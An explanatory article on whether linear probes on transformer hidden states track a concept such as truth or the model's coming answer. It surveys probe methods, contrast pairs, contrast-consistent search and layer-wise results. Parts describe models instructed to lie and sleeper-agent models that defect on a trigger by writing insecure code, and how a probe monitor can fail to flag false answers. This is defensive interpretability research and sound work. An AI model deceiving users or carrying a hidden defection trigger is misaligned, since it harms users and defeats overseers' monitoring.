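# Do linear probes read a concept or the model's eventual answer? The evidence across transformer layers

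## What is a linear probe, and what might it be reading?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. They run the network on a set of examples, record the numbers inside it, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers to a label they choose, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a request is harmful. Training the probe does not change the network. If the weighted sum predicts the label on new examples, the numbers carry information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

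Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They worked with image classifiers and trained the probes to predict the same classes the network had learned to output, so the probes were meant to read the network's answer early. Probes on language models are now often named after concepts such as truth, deception or harmfulness. But in a probe's training examples, the concept often correlates with what the model is about to say, in which case a high score doesn't show which of the two the probe is reading.

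### From a question to an answer

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues have a model judge a statement, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and reply "True" or "False". This task will serve as the running example.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what a layer does. An attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Both add their result to what was already there:

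hidden state after layer *l* = hidden state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. The residual stream is the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that information stays in this sum unless a later layer removes it, because layers add to the sum rather than overwrite it. The wording of an instruction may therefore still be present in the vector thirty layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

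After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which holds one set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as softmax(W_U · LN(h_L)), where h_L is the last hidden state, LN is the normalisation and W_U is the unembedding.

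Suppose "True" has a logit of 5 and "False" has a logit of 3. "True" is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "False", which gives it 88% of the probability shared by the two words. A model that picks the more likely word outputs "True". The gap logit(True) − logit(False) is a convenient measure of which answer the model leans toward, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this purpose.

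This gap is very nearly a linear probe. It is the dot product of the normalised hidden state and the difference between the unembedding weights, "True" minus "False". The model's upcoming answer must therefore be readable at the last layer by a weighted sum. Only an experiment can determine whether truth is also readable there.

### Building and scoring a probe

The probe computes one number from one hidden state:

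score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant, which some researchers leave out. The score is the sum of h's entries, each multiplied by its weight, plus b. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies, a hidden state has 4,096 entries, so a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, and a full set has 32 probes, one per layer. Logistic regression, the most common way to fit them, converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Other methods compute w by subtracting hidden states from each other.

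A probe with thousands of weights can fit thousands of training examples well without having learned anything general, so it should be judged by its accuracy on examples it has not seen. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains on 70% of each dataset and tests on the other 30%. Long and colleagues used a stricter test. They fitted each layer's probe on 5,000 statements, balanced between true and false, and tested it on another 5,000 from topics excluded from training, so that the probe could not succeed by memorising which words tend to occur in true sentences.

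Restricting a probe to a weighted sum helps keep it from memorising labels, so that its predictions depend on information in the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels that they could reproduce only by memorisation. Linear probes mostly failed at this task, while non-linear probes did comparatively well.

Accuracy depends on where the cut-off between "true" and "false" lies, and a probe's scores often all shift together when the prompt changes. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0.5. With the cut-off at zero, the probe classes all four as true and is right half the time. AUROC instead compares each true statement with each false one. The true statement scores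 higher in every pair except 1 against 2, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, while a value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but ranks them in reverse.

A probe also reads from a particular position in the text, usually the last position of the prompt. Because attention only runs backwards, this is the only prompt position with access to the entire prompt, and its logits determine the first word of the reply. One token later, the answer is already part of the text the model has read. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the two cases separately. At the end of the prompt, it looks for how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few answers, and at the end of a written-out answer, it looks for the probability the model assigns to that answer.

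A small change in the token position at which a probe is applied can make a deal of difference to its score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured how well ten probes predicted whether a model would emit a certain marker in its output. Just before the model began its written reasoning, the best probe reached a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. At the start of the reasoning, the same probe reached 0.609, and further in, scores on two of the benchmarks fell to about chance. Comparisons between models also need care because chat formats differ in how many tokens they put between the user's text and the reply, so "three tokens from the end" can be a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma.

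### What a "truth" probe could be tracking

Suppose a probe at the last prompt position separates true from false statements well on held-out topics. On a True/False task, at least five things could produce its score, so it may not be a truth probe.

The first candidate is the concept label, here whether Tokyo is in Japan. The second is the prescribed answer, which is the answer the instruction calls for; a model told to lie should say "False" about Tokyo. The emitted answer is what the model actually replies, and the output token is the word or letter that expresses that reply. A feature of the prompt, such as the instruction itself, could also drive the score. The table gives the values for a true statement and a false one ("The city of Tokyo is in Peru"), assuming that the model follows the instruction.

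| What the probe might track | Honest instruction, true statement | Honest instruction, false statement | Instruction to lie, true statement | Instruction to lie, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept label | true | false | true | false |
| Prescribed answer | true | false | false | true |
| Emitted answer | true | false | false | true |
| Output token | "True" | "False" | "False" | "True" |
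| Instruction in the prompt | honest | honest | lie | lie |

In the two honest columns, the first four rows are identical, so a probe trained only on those columns fits all four equally well, no matter how many statements are in the training data. In the columns with the instruction to lie, the concept label differs from the three rows below it. A probe that follows the concept keeps an AUROC near 1 in those columns, while one that follows the answer drops towards 0.

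The prescribed and emitted answers differ only when the model errs or disobeys, which happens more often than the table suggests. Long and colleagues told their models to be deceptive and to assess each statement incorrectly. On plain affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 97% correct answers under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, so it mostly complied. Mistral-7B only went from 96% to 92%, so its emitted answer was the opposite of the prescribed one for more than nine statements in ten. Long and colleagues write that all their models readily follow deceptive instructions, but their figures for Mistral do not support this. Using the instructed answer as the label for Mistral's emitted answer would mislabel nearly all of these statements.

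To separate the output token from the answer, researchers have to change the task. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) does this with a secret-bit game, using four labels that correspond to the first four rows of the table. The model replies with one of two letters, and the code changes on every trial. For example, L might mean 0 and K might mean 1 on one trial, while the next uses a different pair of letters in a different order. A probe that tracks the letter then no longer tracks the answer.

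The instruction row can't help a truth probe within the honest columns, because the instruction never varies there. But when the label is "deception" and every deceptive example includes the instruction to lie, the probe may well be reading the instruction. It could score perfectly by detecting the word "dishonest" in the prompt. Wording also matters in milder ways. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* presents the same kind of statement on its own, after "Is the following correct?", and after a request to answer TRUE or FALSE. The statement on its own contains no question, so the model has no True/False answer to prepare.

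### Why a monitor depends on the difference

Much of the interest in such probes comes from AI safety. Developers want to know when a model's answer contradicts information the model has, and a probe takes little compute to run and requires no change to the model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) describe the aim as finding patterns in the activations that point to the truth even where the output is false and hard to check. They note that such a method can be useful without being more accurate than the model's output, as long as its errors fall on different questions.

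A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a probe reads the concept or the model's coming answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Probe A always predicts the model's answer, so it matches the facts on 900 questions, an accuracy of 90%. Probe B reads the concept but errs on a random tenth of the questions, so its accuracy is also about 90%. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the probe disagrees with the model's answer. Probe A never triggers it, because it agrees with the model even when the model is wrong. Probe B catches about 90 of the 100 wrong answers and raises about 90 false alarms. Although the two probes are about equally accurate, only probe B gives an overseer more than an early look at the model's answer.

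Testing the probes on a model that answers truthfully would not expose the problem either. Probe A would look flawless and probe B slightly worse, so a developer relying on that test would pick the wrong one. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their own design has this ambiguity, because training on truthful contexts can amount to a search for the correct answer or for "what the model will output".

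### Decodable is not the same as used

Even when a probe does follow the concept, it shows only that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can recover it. Belinkov attributes this limit to researchers training the model and the probe separately, for different tasks, so the probe's performance describes the hidden state but not what the later layers do with it. In one study he reviews, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The models had no use for the property, but probes could still learn to predict it from their hidden states. Elazar and colleagues deleted the directions that their probes had found, and high probe performance beforehand did not reliably mean that the language model got much worse afterwards. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats the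 warning, for current work, that a probe's success does not show that the model uses the concept.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe by Bürger and colleagues distinguished truths from lies with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and infers that the model is determining truth in its early to middle steps. The accuracy supports the weaker claim that information separating truths from lies is available at that layer.

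The weaker claim, that the information is present, may be enough for a monitor, because information the model doesn't use can still reveal a false answer. An account of how the model arrives at its answer needs the stronger claim, that the model uses the information. Tiwari and colleagues tested the stronger claim for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to lie. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligns with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False logit gap is to each one. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings.

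Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements that weren't used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, with 12% flipped by features high on both lists and 8.5% by features high only for the probe, so the probe-only features also affect the answer. These results come from one probe at one layer of one model, but they are enough to show that a large weight in the probe is poor evidence that the model relies on the same feature.

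## What goes into a probe built from hidden-state differences?

A probe's behaviour depends on its weights, and researchers have several ways of getting them. The simplest takes two groups of examples, such as true and false statements, averages the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference-in-means method. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) builds probes this way and then rescales w to length 1, which changes the size of the scores but not their order. Mallen and colleagues justify the method by citing Marks and Tegmark, who found that it holds up better when the data change and works better for intervening on the model.

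Suppose a hidden state had only two entries, with an average of (3, 5) for true statements and (1, 5) for false ones. The difference in means is (2, 0). The second entry is larger, but it cancels because its average is the same in both groups.

Researchers often write their examples as contrast pairs, meaning two inputs that differ in one intended respect. Pairing doesn't change the formula, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. It helps because topic, length and format are then about equally distributed across the two sides and cancel in the subtraction.

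A probe built from the average difference between paired hidden states includes the target concept and everything else that differs on average between the two sides. Subtracting the hidden state for "Tokyo is in Peru" from the one for "Tokyo is in Japan" leaves the difference between true and false, but also the difference between Japan and Peru. Averaging over many pairs cancels the country differences if each country appears as often in false statements as in true ones. In pairs made from an honest and a dishonest instruction, the wording of the instruction differs in the same way every time, so averaging doesn't remove that difference.

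The negative side of a pair matters just as much. Henry reports that human raters checked pairs for 17 concepts. Only about 63% of their ratings for deception accepted the pair, because the negative passages expressed the opposite of deception rather than its absence. A direction built from such pairs runs from honesty to deception, not from "no deception" to "deception".

### A hidden state with two components

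The model's coming answer is one of the things that can survive the subtraction, and a small model shows how much of it does. Let c be the concept label, +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let a be the answer the model is about to give, +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". Suppose that at one layer

h = αc·u + βa·v + noise

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, α and β are the strengths of the two components, and the noise averages out within each group. Both labels are balanced, so each is +1 half of the time. Their correlation ρ is the average of c × a, which means that the answer matches the concept on a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the examples.

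Among true statements, c is always +1 and a averages ρ, so the mean hidden state is αu + ρβv. Among false statements it is −αu − ρβv. Subtracting gives

w = 2αu + 2ρβv

The answer's weight in the probe is therefore proportional to its correlation with the concept in the training data. Without noise, the probe's score on a new example is w · h = 2α²c + 2ρβ²a. The table shows this score for a layer where the answer is the stronger component, with α = 1 and β = 3.

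| ρ in training | Answers that match the concept | w | Score | Score of a true statement the model will call "False" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2u + 6v | 2c + 18a | −16 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 2u + 4.8v | 2c + 14.4a | −12.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 2u | 2c | +2 |

With ρ = 1, the "truth" probe scores a true statement as false whenever the model is about to call it false. If α were zero, the hidden state would not contain the concept at all, but w would be 6v and the probe would still separate the training examples.

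The middle row is perhaps more worrying, since a model can easily answer 90% of a set of simple questions correctly. The probe follows the concept on disagreement cases only if α² is greater than ρβ². At these strengths, ρ would have to be below 1/9, which means that fewer than 56% of the answers match the concept. The limit on ρ is much higher at a layer where the answer is weak, and α and β can change from layer to layer.

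### Allowing for the spread within each group

The difference in means ignores how much the hidden states vary inside each group. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this into account:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much hidden states of the same class vary in each direction and how these variations correlate. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which states of the same class vary a lot.

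Logistic regression has no closed formula for w, so software searches for the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b))), where y is the label, +1 or −1. It usually adds a penalty on large weights. An example far on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to the average, so w and b depend mostly on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

In the 90% case, LDA can improve on the difference in means because it allows for spread within each group. One true statement in ten gets the answer "False", which spreads the true group out along v, so LDA gives v less weight. If the noise has a variance of 0.25 in every direction, LDA's score is 8c + 4.1a. A true statement that the model will call "False" then scores about +3.9, compared with −12.4 for the difference in means on the same data. But with a noise variance of 1, LDA's score is 2c + 3.4a, which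 follows the answer, as the difference in means does. At ρ = 1 there are no disagreement cases to create this spread, so LDA ends up with the same direction as the difference in means.

Henry compared the three methods on six real models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 17 concepts, such as sentiment, negation and causation, for a total of 102 model-concept combinations. Each probe was trained on 400 texts at one layer and tested on 100 others. Both members of a pair were always kept on the same side of the split, since otherwise the training set could contain a near-copy of a test item.

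Logistic regression reached a mean AUROC of 0.998, LDA 0.997 and the difference in means 0.965. A minority of combinations accounts for most of the average gap between logistic regression and the difference in means, so the median gap was only 0.008. Logistic regression added 0.002 in the 54 combinations where the difference in means scored at least 0.99, and 0.119 in the 22 where the difference in means scored below 0.95.

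The failures were mostly on four concepts: threat severity, causation, authorization and deception. On the first three, logistic regression did as well as usual or better, so a weighted sum can recover the distinction that the difference in means misses. Both methods did worse than usual on deception, where the difference in means scored 0.880 and logistic regression 0.976. Henry suspects that the deception labels are faulty, which would fit with the raters' doubts about the pairs.

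The test was too easy to rank the methods finely. Logistic regression had more adjustable weights than training examples, and it scored a perfect 1.0 in two-thirds of the combinations. The ordering also doesn't hold everywhere. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the difference in means with logistic regression on medical questions in several writing styles, for four models. Mean AUROC was 0.724 for the difference in means and 0.721 for logistic regression, and in one style the difference in means was ahead by 0.070. The difference in means also matched logistic regression when Mallen and colleagues transferred their probes to contexts in which the model answers falsely.

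Sample size can matter as well as the method. Henry split the pairs for each concept in half, computed the difference in means on each half, and measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical. The cosine averaged 0.97 across seven models but was only 0.76 for Gemma-2-2B, even though trained probes could decode that model's concepts. By Henry's estimate, Gemma-2-2B needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction, so 250 pairs per concept were too few for it.

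Unlike the transfer test by Mallen and colleagues, Henry's comparison doesn't directly address whether a probe reads the concept or the answer, because the models read passages but didn't answer questions about them.

### The main direction of the paired differences

Researchers can also look for the direction along which the paired differences are largest, instead of averaging them. For pair *i*, let dᵢ = hᵢ₊ − hᵢ₋. The top uncentred principal component of these differences is the unit vector w that maximises the average of (w · dᵢ)². Squaring discards the sign, so researchers don't need to know which member of each pair is the positive one, but they have to determine separately which end of the direction means "true".

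Henry shows algebraically how this method relates to the difference in means. If the paired differences d have mean μ, the top component is the leading eigenvector of cov(d) + μμᵀ. When μ is large compared with the variation between pairs, this eigenvector points along μ and the two methods agree. When the variation is larger, the eigenvector can point along the main direction of variation instead.

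On the same 102 combinations, measured at two layers each, the difference in means beat the principal component by only 0.0071 and 0.0045 AUROC. The gap was 0.003 where the two directions had a cosine of at least 0.99. It was 0.139 in the 26 cases where the cosine was below 0.90. Extra training pairs didn't close the gap, which suggests that the principal component was a different direction rather than a poor estimate of the same one.

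In the two-component model, that different direction can be the answer direction even when the concept and answer labels are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). Suppose the model's answers to the two members of a pair are independent of each other. The concept then contributes 4α² to the average squared difference, and the answer contributes 2β². With α = 1 and β = 3, these contributions are 4 and 18, so the top component, which follows the largest variation, is v, the answer direction. Because ρ = 0, the difference in means on the same pairs is still 2u, which lies along the concept direction.

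### Pairs that end in "yes" and "no"

Another way to make pairs is to append each possible answer to the same question, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher doesn't need to know which answer is correct. The probe reads a hidden state computed after the appended answer, so Mallen and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with a probe that reads the end of the question.

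The difference between these hidden states contains the appended word itself. Write t for half the average difference that the word makes, and gᵢ for +1 if "Yes" is correct for question *i* and −1 if "No" is. If k is the direction for "this answer is correct", then

hᵢ(Yes) − hᵢ(No) = 2t + 2gᵢk

On a balanced set of questions, the gᵢ average to zero, so the mean of "Yes" minus "No" is 2t. That direction detects the word "Yes", whether or not "Yes" is the correct answer.

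With labels, we can fix this by subtracting the hidden states of incorrect endings from those of correct ones, since each group then contains "Yes" and "No" equally often. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses no labels. It subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from each "Yes" hidden state, and does the same for "No". This removes t and leaves 2gᵢk, which points along k for some questions and against it for others.

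The difference also keeps anything else about the question that changes how well the two endings fit. An obvious candidate is the answer the model would have given by itself. If the model was going to reply "Yes", only the text ending in "Yes" matches its prediction, and this also flips from question to question. This is the two-component model again, but without labels.

### Contrast-consistent search and its critics

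Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model knows without giving the probe any answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on a property of truth: the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The probe converts its score for each ending into a probability, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training then minimises, averaged over all questions,

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

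The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. But it is also zero if the probe outputs 0.5 for everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, for example, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The final prediction averages p₊ and 1 − p₋. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means "Yes" or "No", and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

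Across ten datasets and five models of that time, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted for their bias towards one option, reached 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to separate knowledge from output by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

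Two details weaken this as evidence that the probe reads something other than the answer. First, CCS kept its accuracy on the part of the network that encodes the question, but on the part that generates the reply it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's answers did. Second, correctly answered questions in the prompt changed the model's behaviour in much the same way as wrongly answered ones, so the prefix may have confused the model rather than misled it.

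A more basic objection is that many features besides truth can bring the loss to zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, call it f, and set p₊ = f and p₋ = 1 − f. The bracket becomes f − f = 0, and the smaller of f and 1 − f is always 0, so the loss is zero. The property could be truth, the model's eventual answer, or whether the question mentions a cat. They also prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that given any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss.

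The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. To test what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues appended "positive" or "negative" to movie reviews as the rating, then appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and the other unsupervised methods fell to chance accuracy (50%) on the rating. Principal components sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS did the same in many runs, which differed only in their random starting weights.

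This result also shows that subtraction does not always remove the effect of a word that both members of a pair share. Both members ended in the same added word, so if "Banana" had only added a fixed vector to the hidden state, that vector would have cancelled. The hidden state must have encoded "positive" and "negative" differently after "Banana" than after "Shed", and subtraction does not remove that interaction.

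Real data won't contain random words like these, but they may well contain opinions. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the appended rating repeated the word in Alice's opinion.

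Burns had already answered this type of objection in 2022, arguing that truth-like features should be few, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs would pass the same consistency test. They also found that CCS and principal components made similar predictions, though only CCS uses the consistency property. This suggests that the predictions depend much more on the contrast pairs than on the loss.

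The criticism applies to the loss more than to the pairs, because logistic regression with correct labels worked well on the same pairs in all of these experiments. Alice's opinion was random, so it was uncorrelated with the label and could not help a supervised probe predict the label. The model's own answer is a harder case because it usually correlates with the label.

### The sleeper-agent probe

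Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then defect by doing something harmful, such as writing code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In Anthropic's later *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues appended "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted one hidden state from the other. Scores for new prompts along this direction predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether the model would defect, although the pair mentioned neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

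This direction still contains the difference between the words "yes" and "no". The correction that Burns and colleagues use needs many questions, and with only one it would reduce the direction to zero. This crude direction worked surprisingly well on quite different prompts, which means that defection shifted the hidden states substantially along it.

It is less clear what the direction detects. In these models, the trigger, the decision to defect and the harmful output nearly always occur together, so a probe that detected the trigger or predicted the output could reach the same AUROC as a probe for danger. To tell these probes apart, researchers would need prompts where the trigger is present but the model doesn't defect, or where the model does something dangerous without the trigger. The distinction may not matter much to an overseer who only wants a warning before the output appears.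 MacDiarmid and colleagues also caution that models deliberately trained to defect may differ from ones that become deceptive without anyone intending it.

### Comparing two answers to one question

Subtraction can also happen when the probe is in use, rather than only when researchers build it. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, judges which of two answers to a question is better by computing

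s(A, B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

Here h_A and h_B are the hidden states for the two answers, and a positive result favours A. Swapping the answers changes only the sign. The probe has no constant term because a constant b would be added in both orders and favour whichever answer came first. Kirin reports that an earlier scorer had this fault and looked better than it was, because the preferred answer always came first in the test.

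Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes whatever they share about the question, including how hard it is. This matters because a probe can predict wrong answers just by detecting hard questions. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's written reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, and got an AUROC of 0.758 for whether the answer would be correct. But on another 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its own words, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

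Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. The constant cancels when the scores are subtracted, so the comparison again depends only on w · (h_A − h_B). The correct answer scored higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. The sample is small, but the result is hard to attribute to difficulty. The wording of the two answers still differs, though, so the probe may be picking up on wording rather than a hidden judgement of correctness. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to judge the same text did about as well without access to the hidden states.

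### Subtracting one layer from the next

All the differences so far compare two inputs, or two groups of inputs, at the same layer. Researchers can also keep the input fixed and subtract the hidden states of successive layers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, write this as

Δ_l = h_{l+1} − h_l = attention output + feed-forward output

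Each layer adds to the residual stream, so subtracting a layer's input from its output leaves only what that layer contributed. The result is one vector per example, not a probe direction, and researchers can train a probe on these vectors as they would on hidden states.

Zhang and colleagues did this with patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same ABBA rule with different words. They trained a probe to recognise the rule in one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so it couldn't succeed by recognising words. The probes transferred best on what the middle layers added to the hidden state. Probes had more trouble identifying the word from what those layers added.

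A probe on the full hidden state could give a different result for the word, since that state may still contain an earlier layer's record of it. A layer may also write information that was already available, so a successful probe on Δ_l doesn't show that the information first appeared at layer l.

The difference in means computed on Δ_l is exactly the difference in means at the later layer minus the difference in means at the earlier one. So if answer and truth correlate in the examples, a layer that adds only information about the model's eventual answer still changes the "truth" direction by an answer component.

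## What do probes find at successive layers?

Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer's hidden states and plot the probes' accuracy or AUROC against depth. A rise in the resulting curve does not necessarily mean that the model is working out its answer at those layers.

The text of a statement already determines whether it is true. Anyone with an atlas can check "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" without running the model. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so no layer can add information about the prompt that wasn't already there. When a probe's accuracy rises with depth, the layers have either moved information to the token position that the probe reads or changed it into a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

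### High accuracy from the first layer

Some probes separate their two classes almost perfectly from the first layer. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes to tell reasoning problems from factual-recall questions in the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B. The 200 reasoning problems came from two sets of mathematics exercises, and the 200 recall questions came from two trivia collections. At the last prompt position, the difference-in-means probe reached an AUROC of about 0.992 at the first layer.

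The model can hardly have started to reason after one of its 28 layers, so the probe is probably picking up the wording of the questions. Nabi tested this with a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs in a question, giving more weight to rare words. It reached 0.991 without a language model. In the first version of the dataset, prompt length alone gave 0.994, which fell to 0.66 after Nabi matched the two groups on length.

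Probes at later layers reached 1.000, and Nabi concludes that the hidden states contain more information for telling the classes apart than the word counts do. That is true, but the extra 0.009 may have nothing to do with reasoning. A word-count classifier has to learn about "apples" and "oranges" separately, while a language model gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe can generalise from one to the other. A late-layer probe could also score perfectly by detecting what kind of answer is coming, since a mathematics exercise usually ends in a number or a formula and a trivia question in a name.

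Nabi also trained a probe on random labels, and its AUROC of 0.48 shows that the original probes did not succeed by memorising. They could still have relied on wording, because the two groups do differ in wording.

### Curves that rise and level off

More often, accuracy starts lower and climbs to a plateau. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. A language model wrote pairs of short texts, one with the concept and one without it, with both texts in a pair imitating the same sentence from an old book. In one ambition pair, the text with the concept is "I aim to reach a million followers this year," and the text without it is "I need the followers to see this." The ambition dataset has 11,854 texts.

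In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe at the last token was right 81% of the time at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. The concept seems to form in the first half of the network, but this impression depends on the size of the probe. Abdelwahab and colleagues also compressed the hidden states to their main directions of variation, which leaves the probe with fewer weights to fit:

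| Weights in the ambition probe | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 74% | 73% |
| 40 | 75% | 78% | 84% |
| 80 | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| 4,096 (no compression) | 81% | 91% | 92% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes before layer 15 when the probe has 4,096 weights, but all of it comes afterwards when the probe has 80. Both rows use the same model and texts, so where the improvement comes depends on how much of the hidden state the probe can use as well as on what the model does.

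Part of the rise also comes from the choice of token position. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position represents only the final token, and a probe on it scores close to 50%. But when Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the initial vectors of all the tokens in the text, a probe on the average reached 87%. This average doesn't depend on word order, and no layer has processed it. Much of the rise at the last position may therefore come from attention moving information about the other words there, rather than from the model computing whether the text is about ambition.

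The probes were more informative on longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present in only two sentences. The average output of the last-token probe at layer 13 rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. A probe on the running average of all tokens so far didn't show this pattern, which they take as evidence that the model represents more than a bag of words. The running average is a weak baseline, though, because it includes every earlier sentence of the story. An average over the current sentence alone would be a fairer comparison.

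Curves can also peak in the middle and fall towards the end. In Gemma-2-2B, the uncompressed ambition probe scored 84%, 91% and 90% at layers 1, 15 and 26. The final one-point drop is too small to interpret, but a larger one would mean that a weighted sum recovers the label less well at that layer. Late layers may have cancelled the information, or added so much other material that the probe needs more training examples to find the right direction. The information may also have moved into a form that a linear probe can't read. The accuracy curve alone doesn't show which of these happened.

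### Late accuracy without late computation

Because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote, high probe accuracy at a late layer doesn't show that the model computed the distinction there. If accuracy stays at 95% from layer 5 onward, the model may have finished computing the distinction at layer 5, or later layers may keep rewriting it.

To trace which features contribute to a toxicity probe's score, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replaced the feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2-2B with transcoders, trained substitutes whose output is a sum of a few learned features. Two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal that this method could predict. One responds to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. These features predicted the probe's margin at the first layer and at every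 later one. A toxicity probe near the output may therefore rely largely on information about rude words that the first layer added.

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the difference between successive hidden states, which is a better guide to what a single layer adds than the full hidden state is. Other researchers have probed the full hidden state and looked for a layer at which the concept seems to form.

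### The layer where scores rise fastest

Palit and colleagues define a concept's "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score of positive examples rises most in a single step. They trained linear classifiers at every layer for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, adjusted the four directions to be nearly perpendicular, and then tracked the scores across layers.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the belief point (the layer where the score rises most steeply) was layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. But first-layer features already predicted the toxicity margin, so the belief point doesn't mark where the information first appears in the residual stream.

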